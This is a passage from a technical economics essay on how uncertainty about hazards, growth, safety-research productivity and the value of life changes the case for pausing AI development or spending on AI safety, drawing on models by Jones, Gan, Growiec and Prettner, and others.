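| 75% | 25% | 61.1% | 54.5% | −6.6 points |
| 99% | 1% | 19.4% | 28.4% | +9.0 points |

With these odds, the gap is negative unless the full-speed risk is above about 93%. Averaging removes a larger share of the pause's benefit when the risk is low. It cuts the gain in survival from 36 percentage points to 29 at a 75% risk, about a fifth, and from 6.3 points to 4.3 at a 10% risk, nearly a third.

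At low risks this can reverse a decision. Suppose a planner with log utility in Jones's baseline can delay 10% growth by one year, with 2% growth in the meantime. The delay lowers welfare by about 4 units out of 550. If the full-speed risk is 1.4%, racing yields 542.3. Pausing yields 543.3 at the mean protection but 541.7 in expectation. A planner who uses the mean protection therefore pauses, even though racing gives higher expected welfare.

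Using the mean protection also overstates the benefit of long pauses. With a 75% full-speed risk, extending the pause from 12 to 24 months raises survival at the mean protection by 23 points, from 61% to 84%. Expected survival rises by only 7 points, because in half of the cases nothing is learned in the second year either. However long the pause lasts, expected survival can't exceed 62.5%, while survival at the mean protection approaches 100%. For pauses of only a few months, expected survival is close to survival at the mean protection, and even slightly higher, because the remaining hazard is still above 1.

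The same pattern appears in Gan's full simulations, which include the hazard during the pause and the growth of computing power. They show how much each policy lowers a 75% full-speed risk at several productivities. In a pause with safety research, capability research stops for a year and its computing power moves to safety. In an all-customer pause, the freed computing power serves customers, and learning runs at half its usual speed. A safety floor takes computing power from customers without causing any delay.

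| Policy | Remaining cumulative hazard at a = 1 | Fall in risk at a = 0.5 | Fall at a = 1 | Fall at a = 1.5 | Average of a = 0.5 and a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause with safety research | 0.23 | 35.0 points | 54.8 points | 65.5 points | 50.3 points |
| Safety floor | 0.61 | 14.9 points | 29.1 points | 41.0 points | 28.0 points |
| All-customer pause | 0.99 | 8.2 points | 12.3 points | 16.7 points | 12.5 points |

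When productivity is uncertain, the pause with safety research loses 4.5 points and the safety floor loses about one point. The all-customer pause is almost unaffected because it leaves a cumulative hazard very close to 1, where the curve changes direction. The policies that do most for safety therefore lose most when a modeller replaces the mean productivity with the full range.

### What the 40% might already contain

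These gaps are calculated with mean protection held fixed. A modeller could instead average the share of hazard that the pause removes, which is 0% or 87% in the two cases and 44% on average. Removing 44% of the hazard for certain gives a survival chance of 46%, so the gap becomes plus 8.7 points. Survival is always convex in the share removed, for the same reason that it is convex in the hazard.

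The AI Futures Project's 40% is a judgment about the risk itself. If it already averages over good and bad outcomes of safety research, fitting a single productivity to it underestimates the mean. If research still has an even chance of being useless, a 60% overall chance of survival requires a 95% chance in the good case. Mean protection must then be about 1.65, whereas a certain protection of 1.0 gives the same 60%. A planner who starts from the fitted value and then subtracts a penalty for uncertainty would count the uncertainty twice.

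The productivity of safety research may also affect the risk of racing, because laboratories do some safety research even at full speed. Gan runs the simulations with and without this effect. The tables above leave it out, so the full-speed risk stays at 75% whatever the productivity. The other simulations assume that the systems themselves are equally dangerous in every case, so less productive research makes racing riskier. The full-speed risk is then 94% at half the fitted productivity and 99.6% if the research is useless. The same formulas give a risk of about 32% at twice the fitted productivity.

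If safety research is equally likely to be useless or doubly productive, the second convention gives an expected survival of 34% for racing and 48% after a year's pause. The pause is then 13 points better, compared with 36 points at the mean productivity and 29 under the first convention. If safety research doesn't work, a pause doesn't help, and if it works very well, laboratories that race also learn a good deal from it. A pause therefore makes a large difference only at intermediate productivity, which has no weight in this calculation. Which convention is right depends on whether the 75% is a firm judgment about racing or a consequence of one guess about how well safety research works.

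### When the full-speed danger is also uncertain

People disagree about H0 at least as much as about safety research. H0 affects both options, but uncertainty about it still matters to the comparison because the pause shrinks the hazard and with it the spread of possible hazards, whereas uncertainty about an unrelated danger would cancel out.

Let m be the factor by which the pause multiplies hazard, here 0.356. Survival is e^(−H0) when racing and e^(−m·H0) after the pause. If H0 has mean μ, the second-order gaps are

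racing: ½e^(−μ) × variance of H0

pausing: ½m²e^(−mμ) × variance of H0

Racing gains more from the uncertainty than pausing does when μ is below −2·ln(m)/(1−m). For m = 0.356, this threshold is 3.2, which corresponds to a full-speed risk of 96%. The threshold is about 2 for a very short pause and rises with the length of the pause. Above it, pausing gains more, because racing leaves little chance of survival in most cases, while a pause gives a realistic chance of survival in the milder ones.

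Suppose H0 is equally likely to be 0.386 or 2.386, so that its mean is still 1.386 and the full-speed risk is either 32% or 91%. Expected survival is then 38.6% with racing, which is 13.6 points higher than at the mean H0, and 65.0% with a pause, which is only 3.9 points higher. The pause is still much better, but its advantage over racing falls from 36 points to 26.

The calculation changes if the planner holds the mean probability fixed instead of the mean hazard. Survival after the pause equals full-speed survival raised to the power m, which is a concave function when m is below 1. Suppose the full-speed risk is equally likely to be 60% or 90%. Expected survival under racing is 25%, the same as if the risk were certain to be 75%. After the pause, expected survival is 58.1%, compared with 61.1% with the certain risk.

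In the extreme case, a planner believes that AI is either harmless or certain to be fatal, and puts 75% on the second. This planner gains nothing from a pause, because no finite protection reduces an infinite hazard and a harmless AI requires no protection. Yet another planner who states the same 75% risk gains 36 points from a pause. To judge how much a pause is worth, a government needs to know both a forecaster's risk estimate and whether the forecaster thinks the outcome is already settled or depends on how well people prepare.

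### Risk from time and risk from progress

A pause also carries risk because existing systems keep running. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) study when faster technological progress makes a catastrophe more likely, and they distinguish two kinds of risk. The first depends on the level of technology, and its total is the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there. Moving through a range of levels at half the speed therefore doubles the risk from that range, and stagnating permanently at a level with even a small constant hazard makes catastrophe inevitable. The second kind comes from developing something new, as when a laboratory runs a dangerous experiment. If each experiment is equally risky however many take place at once, speed doesn't change the total risk.

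Trammell and Aschenbrenner express this with an exponent ζ, which measures how strongly the hazard responds to the speed of progress. Without a policy response, faster progress lowers total risk if ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged if ζ equals 1 and raises it if ζ is above 1. They note that ζ = 1 is implicit in Jones's model. In a revised version of their paper (2025), they conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high.

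The 2024 paper's result that faster progress is safer requires everything that affects the hazard to speed up together. If safety improves over time even when the frontier doesn't advance, accelerating the dangerous technology can turn a survivable future into a fatal one. This exception reconciles the paper with Gan, whose model lets safety knowledge accumulate while capability stands still. Their apparent disagreement is therefore mostly about how productive research would be during a pause, which nobody has measured.

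Gan models the case in which that productivity is zero. If computing power also stopped growing, the pause would only add exposure. If computing power keeps growing, the laboratory has more of it after the pause and moves through the later, more dangerous levels faster. A 12-month pause at the start therefore lowers the 75% risk by 4.7 points, while one that starts in month 15 raises it by 7.7. The break-even start date is month 12.8. The early pause's benefit depends on the step hazard rising no more than in proportion to speed. If rapid catching up is especially dangerous, even the early pause could raise the risk.

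The hazard during a pause is also uncertain, and survival is convex in it, so there is a positive gap between expected survival and survival at the average hazard. At the start of Gan's scenario, the hazard is about 0.24% a month. If researchers learn nothing during a 12-month pause, and the hazard is equally likely to be zero or twice that figure, the gap is 0.04 percentage points. In month 15, the hazard during a pause is about 5% a month, and the same assumptions give a gap of 10 percentage points. The gap is large when pausing is most dangerous, so it weakens the case against a late pause but does not make one attractive.

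Uncertainty about the source of risk also makes expected survival under a slowdown higher than survival at the average inputs. Gan assumes that time and progress each account for half of the hazard at full speed. Suppose instead that one of them accounts for all of it, with equal odds on which, and that a slowdown halves the speed of development without producing extra safety knowledge. Racing gives 25% survival either way. The slowdown also gives 25% if all the risk comes from progress, but 6.3% if it all comes from time. The average is 15.6%, compared with 12.5% for the even split. The slowdown is still worse than racing because it adds no safety knowledge in this example.

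This gap matters more for longer pauses. *Agreements Have a Clock* examines a proposal by the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to stop frontier development in 2035, at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. If the systems used during those five years are equally likely to carry a hazard of zero or 10% a year, expected survival is 80.3%, compared with 77.9% at a constant 5%. The effective hazard falls from 5% to 3.8% a year over the pause, even if safety research achieves nothing.

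## One policy for all cases versus the average of the best policies

A planner choosing between racing and pausing only has to rank two fixed options. When the choice is an amount, such as a budget for safety research or the number of years to run an AI, another mistake is to work out the best amount for each possible case, average those amounts and recommend the result. This average weights every case by its probability, but it can differ from the single amount that maximizes expected welfare.

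Uncertainty about an input therefore leads to three different amounts. The plug-in policy is the best amount at the mean inputs. The expected-welfare policy is the single amount that maximizes average welfare across all the cases. The average optimum is the mean of the amounts the planner would choose if they knew which case was true.

In the run-length model, the average optimum can be far from the expected-welfare policy. With log utility, Jones's best run is 40 years at a hazard of 1% a year and zero at 2%. If the two hazards are equally likely, the average optimum is 20 years, compared with 6.7 for the plug-in policy and 7.5 for the expected-welfare policy. On a scale where never starting the AI gives a welfare of 6, a run of 7.5 years gives 6.04 and a run of 20 years gives 5.96, so following the average optimum is worse than never starting. If the two hazards are instead 0.2% and 2.8%,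 the average optimum is 220 years, which is too short because expected welfare peaks at about 440.

Running the AI for 40 years is good advice only for a planner who knows that the hazard is 1%, and never starting is good advice only for one who knows that it is 2%. A planner who doesn't know which hazard is correct has to choose one run length and accept its results in both cases, so the average of the two policies isn't a recommendation for any planner.

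Lemoine and Rudik (2017), in *Managing Climate Change Under Uncertainty*, explain why it is a mistake to run a model many times with different parameter values and average the resulting policies. The economist is unsure which value to enter, but the policymaker inside each run knows the value and chooses accordingly. Averaging therefore amounts to assuming that everyone will learn the truth before setting policy. In a two-period example, they show that the average matches the best policy under uncertainty only under conditions that most standard utility functions violate. Crost and Traeger (2013), in *Optimal climate policy*, found that averaging policies in a standard climate model gave the wrong size for the effect of uncertainty and could even give the wrong sign.

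### A budget for safety

The spending model in Jones's 2025 paper takes it for granted that AI will arrive and asks how much of its income a society should spend on making it safer. A representative person has an income of 1 and spends a share x of it on reducing the risk. After T years the danger arrives once, and either everyone dies or nobody does. The person chooses x to maximize

u(1−x) + (1−p(x))·β·V

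Here V is the value of the person's remaining life after the danger has passed, and β is a discount factor. The person is selfish, so future generations count for nothing. The one-time risk falls with spending:

p(x) = (1−φ)p0 + φ·p0·e^(−αx)

With no spending the risk is p0, and spending can remove at most a share φ of it. The parameter α measures how quickly spending works, and equals −T·ln(1−ξ), where ξ is the share of the removable risk that one full year of GDP would eliminate. (Jones writes δ for p and θ for γ.)

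At the best x, the utility lost by spending a little more equals the value of the extra safety:

u′(1−x) = −p′(x)·β·V

Jones rearranges this condition to make it easier to read. Spending on safety, as a ratio to consumption, should equal the percentage fall in risk from 1% more spending, times the risk, times the value of life measured in years of consumption. With deliberately low guesses of 0.01, 1% and 180, the product is 1.8%. With γ = 2, which Jones uses throughout, the condition becomes

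1/(1−x)² = α·φ·p0·β·V·e^(−αx)

Jones sets p0 at 1%, φ and ξ at one half and T at 10 years. V starts at 180 years of consumption, which is $10 million divided by the $56,000 that an average American consumes a year. In ten years, today's 40-year-old will have about 30 years left instead of 40, so Jones cuts V to 135, and discounting at 1% a year brings it to 122. The removable risk is then worth 0.5 × 1% × 122, or 0.61 years of consumption, and α is 6.9. The best share to spend is 15.8% of GDP, and spending it cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

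That share looks too high. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, and in the model it takes the whole sum to get the risk down to 0.67%. But a third of a percentage point less risk, multiplied by 122 years of consumption, is worth only 0.41 years of consumption, far less than the 1.58 given up. The share comes out too high because the model measures V in years of consumption and then compares V with the utility lost in one year, although the spending lasts ten. Jones's introduction does spread the cost, turning a willingness to pay of more than a year's GDP into about 5% of GDP a year over two decades. The equation doesn't, and Jones's slides from August 2025 use the same equation.

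With T at 10, charging for every year of spending has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. At a baseline risk of 1%, the first dollar then buys only 42 cents' worth of safety, and the best budget is zero. The 15.8% would be right for a baseline risk of 10%, the higher of the two medians that Jones cites from a survey of AI researchers. The case for large budgets therefore depends more on risks as high as those researchers report than on the 1% in Jones's baseline. Unless noted, the calculations below keep his equation so that they can be compared with his results.

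### Which inputs carry a gap

Jones treats all five inputs as uncertain and gives each a uniform distribution, in which every value within a range is equally likely.

| Input | Baseline | Range | Does uncertainty about it change the best single budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending (p0) | 1% | 0% to 2% | No |
| Share of the risk that spending can remove (φ) | 50% | 0% to 100% | No |
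| Value of remaining life (V) | 180 years of consumption | 90 to 270 years | No |
| Share of removable risk eliminated by a year's GDP (ξ) | 50% | 0% to 99% | Yes |
| Years until the danger arrives (T) | 10 | 5 to 20 | Yes |

Jones then draws a value for each input, solves for the best share, and repeats this 10 million times. The mean of the best shares is 8.1% of GDP. The best share is zero in 33.1% of the runs and at least 1% in 65.1%. When Jones widens the range for p0 to between 0% and 10%, the mean rises to 20.7% and the proportion of runs with zero spending falls to 12.8%. The exercise works as a robustness test, which is how he presents it. But 8.1% and 20.7% are averages of the best shares across runs, and someone who has to set a single budget needs the share that maximizes expected welfare instead.

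To find it, write the net benefit of spending a share x:

φ·p0·β·V·(1 − e^(−αx)) − [1/(1−x) − 1]

The bracket is the utility lost from lower consumption. The inputs p0, φ and V enter only as a product in front. If they are independent, the mean of the product is the product of the means, so spreading them out around the same means leaves expected net benefit unchanged for every x. A planner who knows that p0 is 1% should spend the same amount as one who thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 2%. Likewise, only the mean of p mattered for the one-time risk in the choice between racing and pausing.

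The best share depends on whether p0 and φ are independent. Suppose the most dangerous kinds of AI are also the hardest to make safe, so that p0 is either 0.5% with three quarters of the risk removable or 1.5% with only one quarter removable. The means of p0 and φ are still 1% and one half, but the mean of their product falls by a quarter and the best share drops from 15.8% to 12.7%.

Estimates vary most widely for the value of life. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones, infers it from US spending on defence against asteroids, which also threaten everyone at once. She puts that spending at a generous $3 billion and the resulting fall in the ten-year risk to Americans at about 12 in a million. This implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses. The best budget in Jones's equation is zero at her figure and 15.8%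 of GDP at his. A planner who gives the two figures equal odds should use their mean and spend 9.4% of GDP, whereas the average of the two best budgets is 7.9%. Chevalier doesn't insist that her figure is what people value. She suggests that spending may also be low because voters find tiny probabilities hard to judge and countries free-ride on each other's spending.

Effectiveness is different because ξ enters the exponent through α. At the baseline share of 15.8%, a little more spending is worth the most when ξ is near the middle of its range. If ξ is 20%, it is worth 68% as much as at ξ = 50%, because spending does little. If ξ is 80%, it is worth 54% as much, because earlier spending has already removed most of the removable risk. Averaged over the whole range from 0% to 99%, extra spending at that point is worth about a third less than in the baseline calculation. The planner should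 therefore spend less. With only ξ uncertain and T fixed at 10, expected welfare peaks when spending is 11.9% of GDP.

Uncertainty about effectiveness (ξ) makes a large safety budget harder to justify but a small one easier. The value of the first dollar spent is proportional to α, which is convex in ξ, so α averages 9.5 over the range of ξ, compared with 6.9 at ξ = 50%. A planner who is sure that ξ is 50% therefore spends nothing if p0 is below 0.24%, while one who is unsure about ξ starts spending at 0.17%.

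If the danger comes later, the period T is longer. This leaves more years for spending, which raises α, but fewer years of life to save, and those years are discounted more. When T can be anywhere between 5 and 20 years and ξ is also uncertain, expected welfare peaks at spending of 10.6% of GDP. The plug-in policy, which sets both inputs to their means, is 14.4%, using a T of 12.5 years rather than the baseline 10.

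| Uncertain inputs | Plug-in policy | Expected-welfare policy | Average optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only p0, from 0% to 2% | 15.8% | 15.8% | 13.7% |
| Only ξ, from 0% to 99% | 15.9% | 11.9% | 10.8% |
| All five | 14.4% | 10.6% | 8.1% |
| All five, with p0 from 0% to 10% | 28.9% | 27.3% | 20.7% |

The first row is the clearest evidence against the average optimum. In this model, uncertainty about p0 alone shouldn't change the safety budget, but averaging the best shares cuts it from 15.8% to 13.7%. An economist who compared the two figures would wrongly conclude from this model that uncertainty about the danger is a reason to spend less on safety.

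Spending the wrong share loses less net benefit than the spread of the shares suggests, because net benefit is fairly flat near its peak. With all five inputs uncertain, a planner who spent the average optimum of 8.1% would lose about 3% of the net benefit available at 10.6%, and one who spent the plug-in 14.4% would lose about 5.5%. This ranking depends on the input ranges. In the run-length example, the average optimum was the one that did worse than not starting.

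### Why the average of the best shares is too low

The best share rises more and more slowly as the danger grows. Taking logarithms of the condition for the best x gives

αx − 2·ln(1−x) = ln(α·φ·p0·β·V)

so x responds to the logarithm of the danger, and the second term on the left slows it further. If p0 rises from 1% to 1.5%, the best share goes from 15.8% to 20.2%. If p0 falls to 0.5%, the best share goes to 8.3%. The average of these two shares is 14.2%, below the 15.8% that is best at the average risk. A dangerous case adds less to the average optimum than an equally distant safe case takes away.

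A planner who chooses one budget to maximize expected welfare weights the benefits in each case in proportion to p0. Each extra dollar saves three times as many lives when p0 is 1.5% as when it is 0.5%, so the benefits in the first case get three times the weight. The average of the two cases' best budgets gives both cases the same weight.

The 33.1% of Jones's runs where the best policy is to spend nothing also pull the mean down. The best share averages about 12.1% across the other runs and 8.1% across all of them. A planner can't tell in advance which kind of run matches reality, so the 33.1% is not a one-in-three chance that society should spend nothing. If the danger turns out to be tiny or the spending useless, the planner will have wasted the money, but the expected-welfare calculation already includes that waste.

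The rule that spending can't be negative raises the average. Without it, the equation would give negative spending whenever the danger was very small. With only p0 uncertain, allowing negative values would lower the average optimum from 13.7% to roughly 12.4%. The rule and the curvature therefore have opposite effects, and the curvature's effect is larger in all of Jones's simulations.

If the model counts the cost of every year of spending and p0 ranges from 0% to 2%, expected welfare is highest with no spending, because even the first dollar costs more than it is worth on average. In some runs, p0, φ and ξ are all high and the best share is positive, so the average of the best shares is above zero. A modeller who relied on that average would recommend a safety budget that lowers expected welfare. If p0 instead ranges from 0% to 10%, with every year's cost still counted, expected welfare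 peaks when spending is about 5.3% of GDP.

### When the average optimum is the right number

The average of the best policies is the correct forecast of average spending if the planner will learn the true parameter values before deciding. When only p0 is uncertain, this average is 13.7% of GDP, with spending ranging from nothing to 23% depending on the value of p0.

The modeller can also use the same runs to calculate how much learning the true parameter would raise welfare, by averaging welfare across the runs instead of averaging policies. Knowing p0 before choosing the budget would raise the expected net benefit of safety spending by about 16%. The gain is much larger in the run-length model. If the hazard is either 1% or 2%, the best choice made without knowing it improves on never starting by only 0.04 units of welfare, while a planner who knows the hazard gains 0.35 on average.

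Real planners fall somewhere in between, since they learn a little at a time. Lemoine and Rudik distinguish a policy that fixes every future year's choice today from a rule that sets each year's choice according to what has happened by then. If the planner follows it, the rule can't do worse than the fixed policy, but it is much harder to compute because the best choice today depends on what the planner might learn from it. Jones's spending model has a single decision, so the planner can't learn and adjust. A government with ten annual budgets could, since early spending would show whether safety research works, which is a reason to start earlier than the single-decision model implies.

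Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raises the same point in his slides, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* He writes both of Jones's models as one problem, in which the planner picks an action that changes the probability of catastrophe and people's utility if no catastrophe happens. He then asks whether expected utility is the right goal when nobody knows the probabilities, and mentions the alternative of choosing the action with the best worst case.

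That rule leads to a budget of zero in Jones's model, even though it sounds cautious. His ranges for φ and ξ both start at zero, so for any budget the worst case is a world with the highest p0 and no removable risk, where spending achieves nothing. A planner following this rule would spend money on safety only after ruling out that the spending is useless, much as Gan's regulator could promise nothing until it had ruled out unproductive research.

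## How the gaps combine in the choice to race or pause

A planner who is unsure how fast AI would make the economy grow is usually also unsure how dangerous it would be, so the decision involves several gaps at once. The table gives the direction of each gap when γ is above 1. The third column shows which policy gains when the planner averages welfare over the input's possible values instead of calculating welfare at the input's mean.

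| Uncertain input | Welfare as a function of the input | Policy that gains from averaging | What removes or reverses this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth with AI | Concave | Pause | No effect at γ = 1; race gains if γ is below 1 |
| Hazard over a fixed period | Convex | Race | Pause gains if the planner had been using the median and most cases are safe |
| Permanent hazard | Convex, with a larger gap at low discount rates | Race | Pause gains if the planner holds the mean waiting time fixed |
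| Mortality with AI | Convex | Race | Pause gains if the planner holds mean life expectancy fixed |
| Protection gained from a pause | Concave if the remaining cumulative hazard is below 1 | Race | Pause gains if the remaining cumulative hazard is above 1 |
| One-time risk | Linear | Neither | Pause gains if fast growth and high risk come together |

The mortality row depends on how people state their forecasts. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper that counts only the interests of people now alive, states them as life expectancies. It assumes 40 remaining years without superintelligence and either 1,400 or 60 after a successful launch. Without discounting, the value of a successful launch is proportional to life expectancy, so people should accept a one-time risk of up to 97.1% for 1,400 years and 33.3% for 60. A planner who gives the two outcomes equal odds should accept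 up to 94.5%, the cutoff at the mean of 730 years. Averaging the two cutoffs gives only 65.2%. If the planner discounts the future, later centuries count for less, and uncertainty about life expectancy lowers the welfare of racing.

The same paper shows how using a compromise value can mislead a planner about how long to pause. If the risk at launch starts at 50%, the best delay is zero when safety work cuts that risk by 1% a year, 9.4 years when it cuts it by 10% a year, and 3.9 years when it cuts it by 50% a year. A planner unsure whether the rate is 1% or 50% who settled on 10% would wait more than twice as long as is best at either rate.

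The row for one-time risk takes the mean of p as given, but people often build p out of other uncertain numbers. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner use four probabilities: that AI able to do all valuable work arrives (p1), that it takes over the main decisions (p2), that its goals then conflict with human welfare (p3), and that goals which were good at first go wrong later and cannot be corrected (p4). The risk of doom is

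p1·p2·p3 + p1·p2·(1−p3)·p4

If all four probabilities are 0.5, the risk is 19%. The formula is linear in each probability, so the mean risk stays at 19% if they are uncertain but independent, with the same means. If instead the four are either all 0.2 or all 0.8, with equal odds, each still has a mean of 0.5 but the mean risk is 31%. People who are pessimistic about one step are often pessimistic about the others, so multiplying the average answers to separate questions will tend to understate the danger.

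### A worked decision

In an illustration based on Jones's baseline with γ = 2, pausing is worth 325. Racing exposes everyone to ten years of hazard all at once. There is a 90% chance that the hazard is 0.1% a year and a 10% chance that it is 4.3%. Growth with AI is equally likely to be 2% or 18%, whatever the hazard.

The mean hazard is 0.52% a year, which gives a cumulative hazard of 0.052 and a risk of 5.07%. Averaging the risks in the two cases, 1.0% and 34.9%, gives an expected risk of 4.39%. The cutoff is 4.88% at the mean growth rate of 10% and 2.99% when the planner averages over growth rates.

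| Hazard | Growth with AI | Risk | Cutoff | Welfare of racing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Mean | 1.00% | 4.88% | 338.3 | Race |
| Mean | Mean | 5.07% | 4.88% | 324.4 | Pause |
| Averaged over | Mean | 4.39% | 4.88% | 326.7 | Race |
| Mean | Averaged over | 5.07% | 2.99% | 318.0 | Pause |
| Averaged over | Averaged over | 4.39% | 2.99% | 320.3 | Pause |

The planner with mean inputs overestimates both the risk and the benefit but correctly pauses. A planner who corrects the risk but keeps the mean growth rate wrongly races. Correcting one input can therefore be worse than correcting neither, so it's risky to model the hazard carefully while relying on a single growth forecast.

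Because hazard and growth are independent here, expected welfare is the expected chance of survival times expected welfare given survival, so the combined gap is close to the sum of the separate gaps. Averaging over the hazard alone raises the welfare of racing by 2.31 units, and averaging over growth alone lowers it by 6.33. Averaging over both lowers it by 4.06, which is 0.05 away from the sum. If the dangerous case could occur only when growth was fast, the welfare of racing would fall by another 0.34 units.

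Ordinary growth is uncertain too. Suppose it will be 1% or 3%, with equal odds, both under a pause and if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. Pausing's lead over racing then shrinks from 4.7 units to 3.8.

Medical progress would change the choice much more easily. At γ = 2, the two policies tie if there is a 4.3% chance, independent of everything else, that AI halves ordinary mortality, so a small chance of longer lives offsets the entire growth gap. Leaving mortality out because the evidence is thin amounts to setting that chance to zero.

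### How far the inputs must move

The gaps could change the verdict in this example because the risk was close to the cutoff. Varying only the probability of the dangerous hazard, which was 10%, shows how close the risk has to be.

| Method | Planner races if the dangerous case is less likely than |
|---|---|
| Mean hazard, mean growth | 9.5% |
| Hazard averaged over, mean growth | 11.4% |
| Both averaged over | 5.9% |

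Racing is better under all three methods if the dangerous case has less than a 5.9% chance, and pausing is better under all three above 11.4%. The mean inputs therefore give the right verdict for someone who puts the chance at 2% or 25%. Between 5.9% and 9.5%, the mean inputs point to racing even though pausing is better. The median hazard doesn't help here because it stays at 0.1% until the dangerous case is more likely than not.

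The size of the growth gap depends on the spread of the forecasts. If growth with AI will be either 5% or 15%, instead of 2% or 18%, racing and pausing are worth almost exactly the same. With a narrower spread around 10%, racing is better.

The range of γ in which the method matters is also narrow. With the original hazards, racing is better at mean inputs if γ is below 1.97. Averaging over the hazard raises that limit to 2.09, and averaging over both inputs lowers it to 1.74. At γ = 1.5 the cutoff is 6.8% even after averaging over growth, so racing is better by every method. At γ = 3 the cutoff is at most 1.9%, so the planner pauses unless they use the median hazard. Economists disagree about γ by more than the difference between 1.74 and 2.09, so for many of them the choice of γ will determine whether racing is better, regardless of the gaps.

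### Cutoffs in Growiec and Prettner's model

*The Economics of p(doom)* is a good test of how often the gaps matter, because it reports cutoffs for many combinations of inputs. The planner compares ordinary growth of 1.75% a year with faster growth that carries a one-time risk of immediate extinction. (The paper writes θ for γ and ρ for r.) These are the highest acceptable risks at a discount rate of 3%:

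| Growth with AI | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.7% | 0.11% | 0.00055% |
| 10% | 19.5% | 0.18% | 0.00085% |
| 20% | 34.9% | 0.25% | 0.00107% |
| 30% | 45.4% | 0.28% | 0.00115% |
| 40% | 52.9% | 0.30% | 0.00120% |

In Growiec and Prettner's preferred case, with γ = 1.5 and 30% growth, the planner accepts a risk of up to 0.28%. (One passage in the paper gives 0.0028%, which contradicts the table and the later discussion.) Raising growth from 5% to 40% at γ = 1.5 nearly triples this maximum, but raising γ from 1 to 1.5 at 30% growth divides it by about 160. At γ = 0.7, the planner accepts a risk of up to 40% for 5% growth, and any risk short of certain extinction for growth of 10% or more.

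The cutoffs at γ = 1.5 and 2 are far lower than Jones's because being alive is worth more in Growiec and Prettner's model. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption and measure consumption in multiples of that level. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times subsistence, as if one dollar a year were enough to live on. At γ = 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's baseline. If it were worth six and everything else stayed the same, the cutoff would be 15.8% instead of 0.28%.

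Uncertainty about growth matters much less than this. Suppose growth with AI will be either 5% or 40%, with equal odds. At γ = 1.5, the cutoff is 0.26% at the mean growth rate of 22.5% and 0.20% when the planner averages over the two cases. The paper leaves out uncertain growth on the grounds that it would add complexity without changing the main insights, which is right for the planner in its preferred case. The paper also lists well-known estimates of the risk of doom, from below 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to above 95% for the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Only the 0.38% estimate from a group of forecasters with strong track records is near 0.28%. For all the others, the choice to race or pause is the same however the planner treats growth.

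This changes if a year of life is worth six years of consumption. The cutoff at γ = 1.5 is then 14.9% at mean growth and 11.9% after averaging. Many of the listed risk estimates lie between 10% and 25%, and a planner who put the risk at 13% would race under the first calculation and pause under the second. The gaps matter more under Jones's assumptions than under Growiec and Prettner's, mainly because his cutoffs fall within the range of people's risk estimates.

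Averaging the cutoffs in a table can also understate the risk a planner should accept. With γ = 1 and equal odds of 5% or 40% growth, the average of the two cutoffs is 30.8%, but a planner who averages welfare should accept a risk of up to 37.9%. The cutoff is 1 − U(g0)/U(g_ai), which is concave in the welfare of the world with AI, so the average cutoff can't exceed the cutoff of averaged welfare as long as the welfare of pausing is the same in every case. The error is largest when the cutoffs are large and far apart. At γ = 1.5 both methods give 0.20%, because the formula is almost a straight line over such a small range.

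No average across the columns makes sense, because the units of welfare change with γ.

Another limitation of the paper, which affects the growth gap, is that CRRA utility uses γ both for how much people dislike risk and for how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. Growiec and Prettner suggest that a more general utility function that separates the two would allow a more rigorous analysis. With such a function, a planner who disliked gambles more than uneven consumption would have a larger growth gap than the one calculated here.

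### Ambiguity aversion

All these calculations give a 10% chance of a dangerous hazard a weight of exactly 10%. Many people would object that nobody knows the chance is 10%. They would treat a risk with known odds, such as a lottery, differently from what economists call an ambiguous risk, whose odds are a guess.

In 2005 Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a model of this attitude. The planner computes expected welfare separately for each possible hazard, applies a second function, φ, to each result, and averages the transformed values. If φ is a straight line, the planner maximises ordinary expected welfare. If φ is concave, the planner is averse to ambiguity, and bad cases get more weight than their probabilities alone would give them.

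A logarithmic φ has a striking effect in the model of racing. Over T years the welfare of racing is e^(−hT)·U, and its logarithm is

ln U − hT

This is linear in h, so its average depends only on the mean hazard. A planner with a logarithmic φ therefore ranks racing and pausing the same way as a planner who plugs in the mean hazard, and the hazard gap disappears. A φ that curves more than the logarithm makes racing look worse than it does at the mean hazard.

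In the worked example with 10% growth, racing is worth 338.3 if the hazard is low and 222.3 if it is high. The ordinary average is 326.7, which favours racing. With a logarithmic φ, the planner values the gamble at 324.4 and pauses, as if the high hazard had a probability of 12% instead of 10%. Weaker aversion would also be enough for a pause if φ has the same form as CRRA utility, since φ's curvature only has to exceed about 0.74, compared with 1 for the logarithm.

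The extreme version is to judge each policy by its worst case alone. Racing is then valued at 222, and the planner pauses even if the probability of the dangerous hazard is one in a million. The rule is not reliably cautious, though, because in the worst case spending on safety achieves nothing, as with the safety budget and Gan's guarantees.

### Worst cases over what firms learn

Some worst-case rules still average over hazards. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an AI firm decides how far to scale up a technology that is either beneficial or harmful and can't be reversed. The firm and the regulator learn by scaling up, which risks harm, and by waiting, which delays the benefits. The firm may learn more than the regulator, and it may gain more than society if things go well or lose less if they go badly. The regulator wants the policy with the best worst-case result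 across everything the firm might learn and all the preferences it might have.

The answer is a speed limit, a cap on the scale of the technology at each date, which the regulator revises as it learns. The cap is the path the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. The firm pays nothing below the cap. If a firm that knows more goes slower than the cap allows, it does so to keep the option of stopping if bad news arrives, and society benefits from that at least as much as the firm does. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, with a finite number of technology levels, this is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would always be willing to carry out later.

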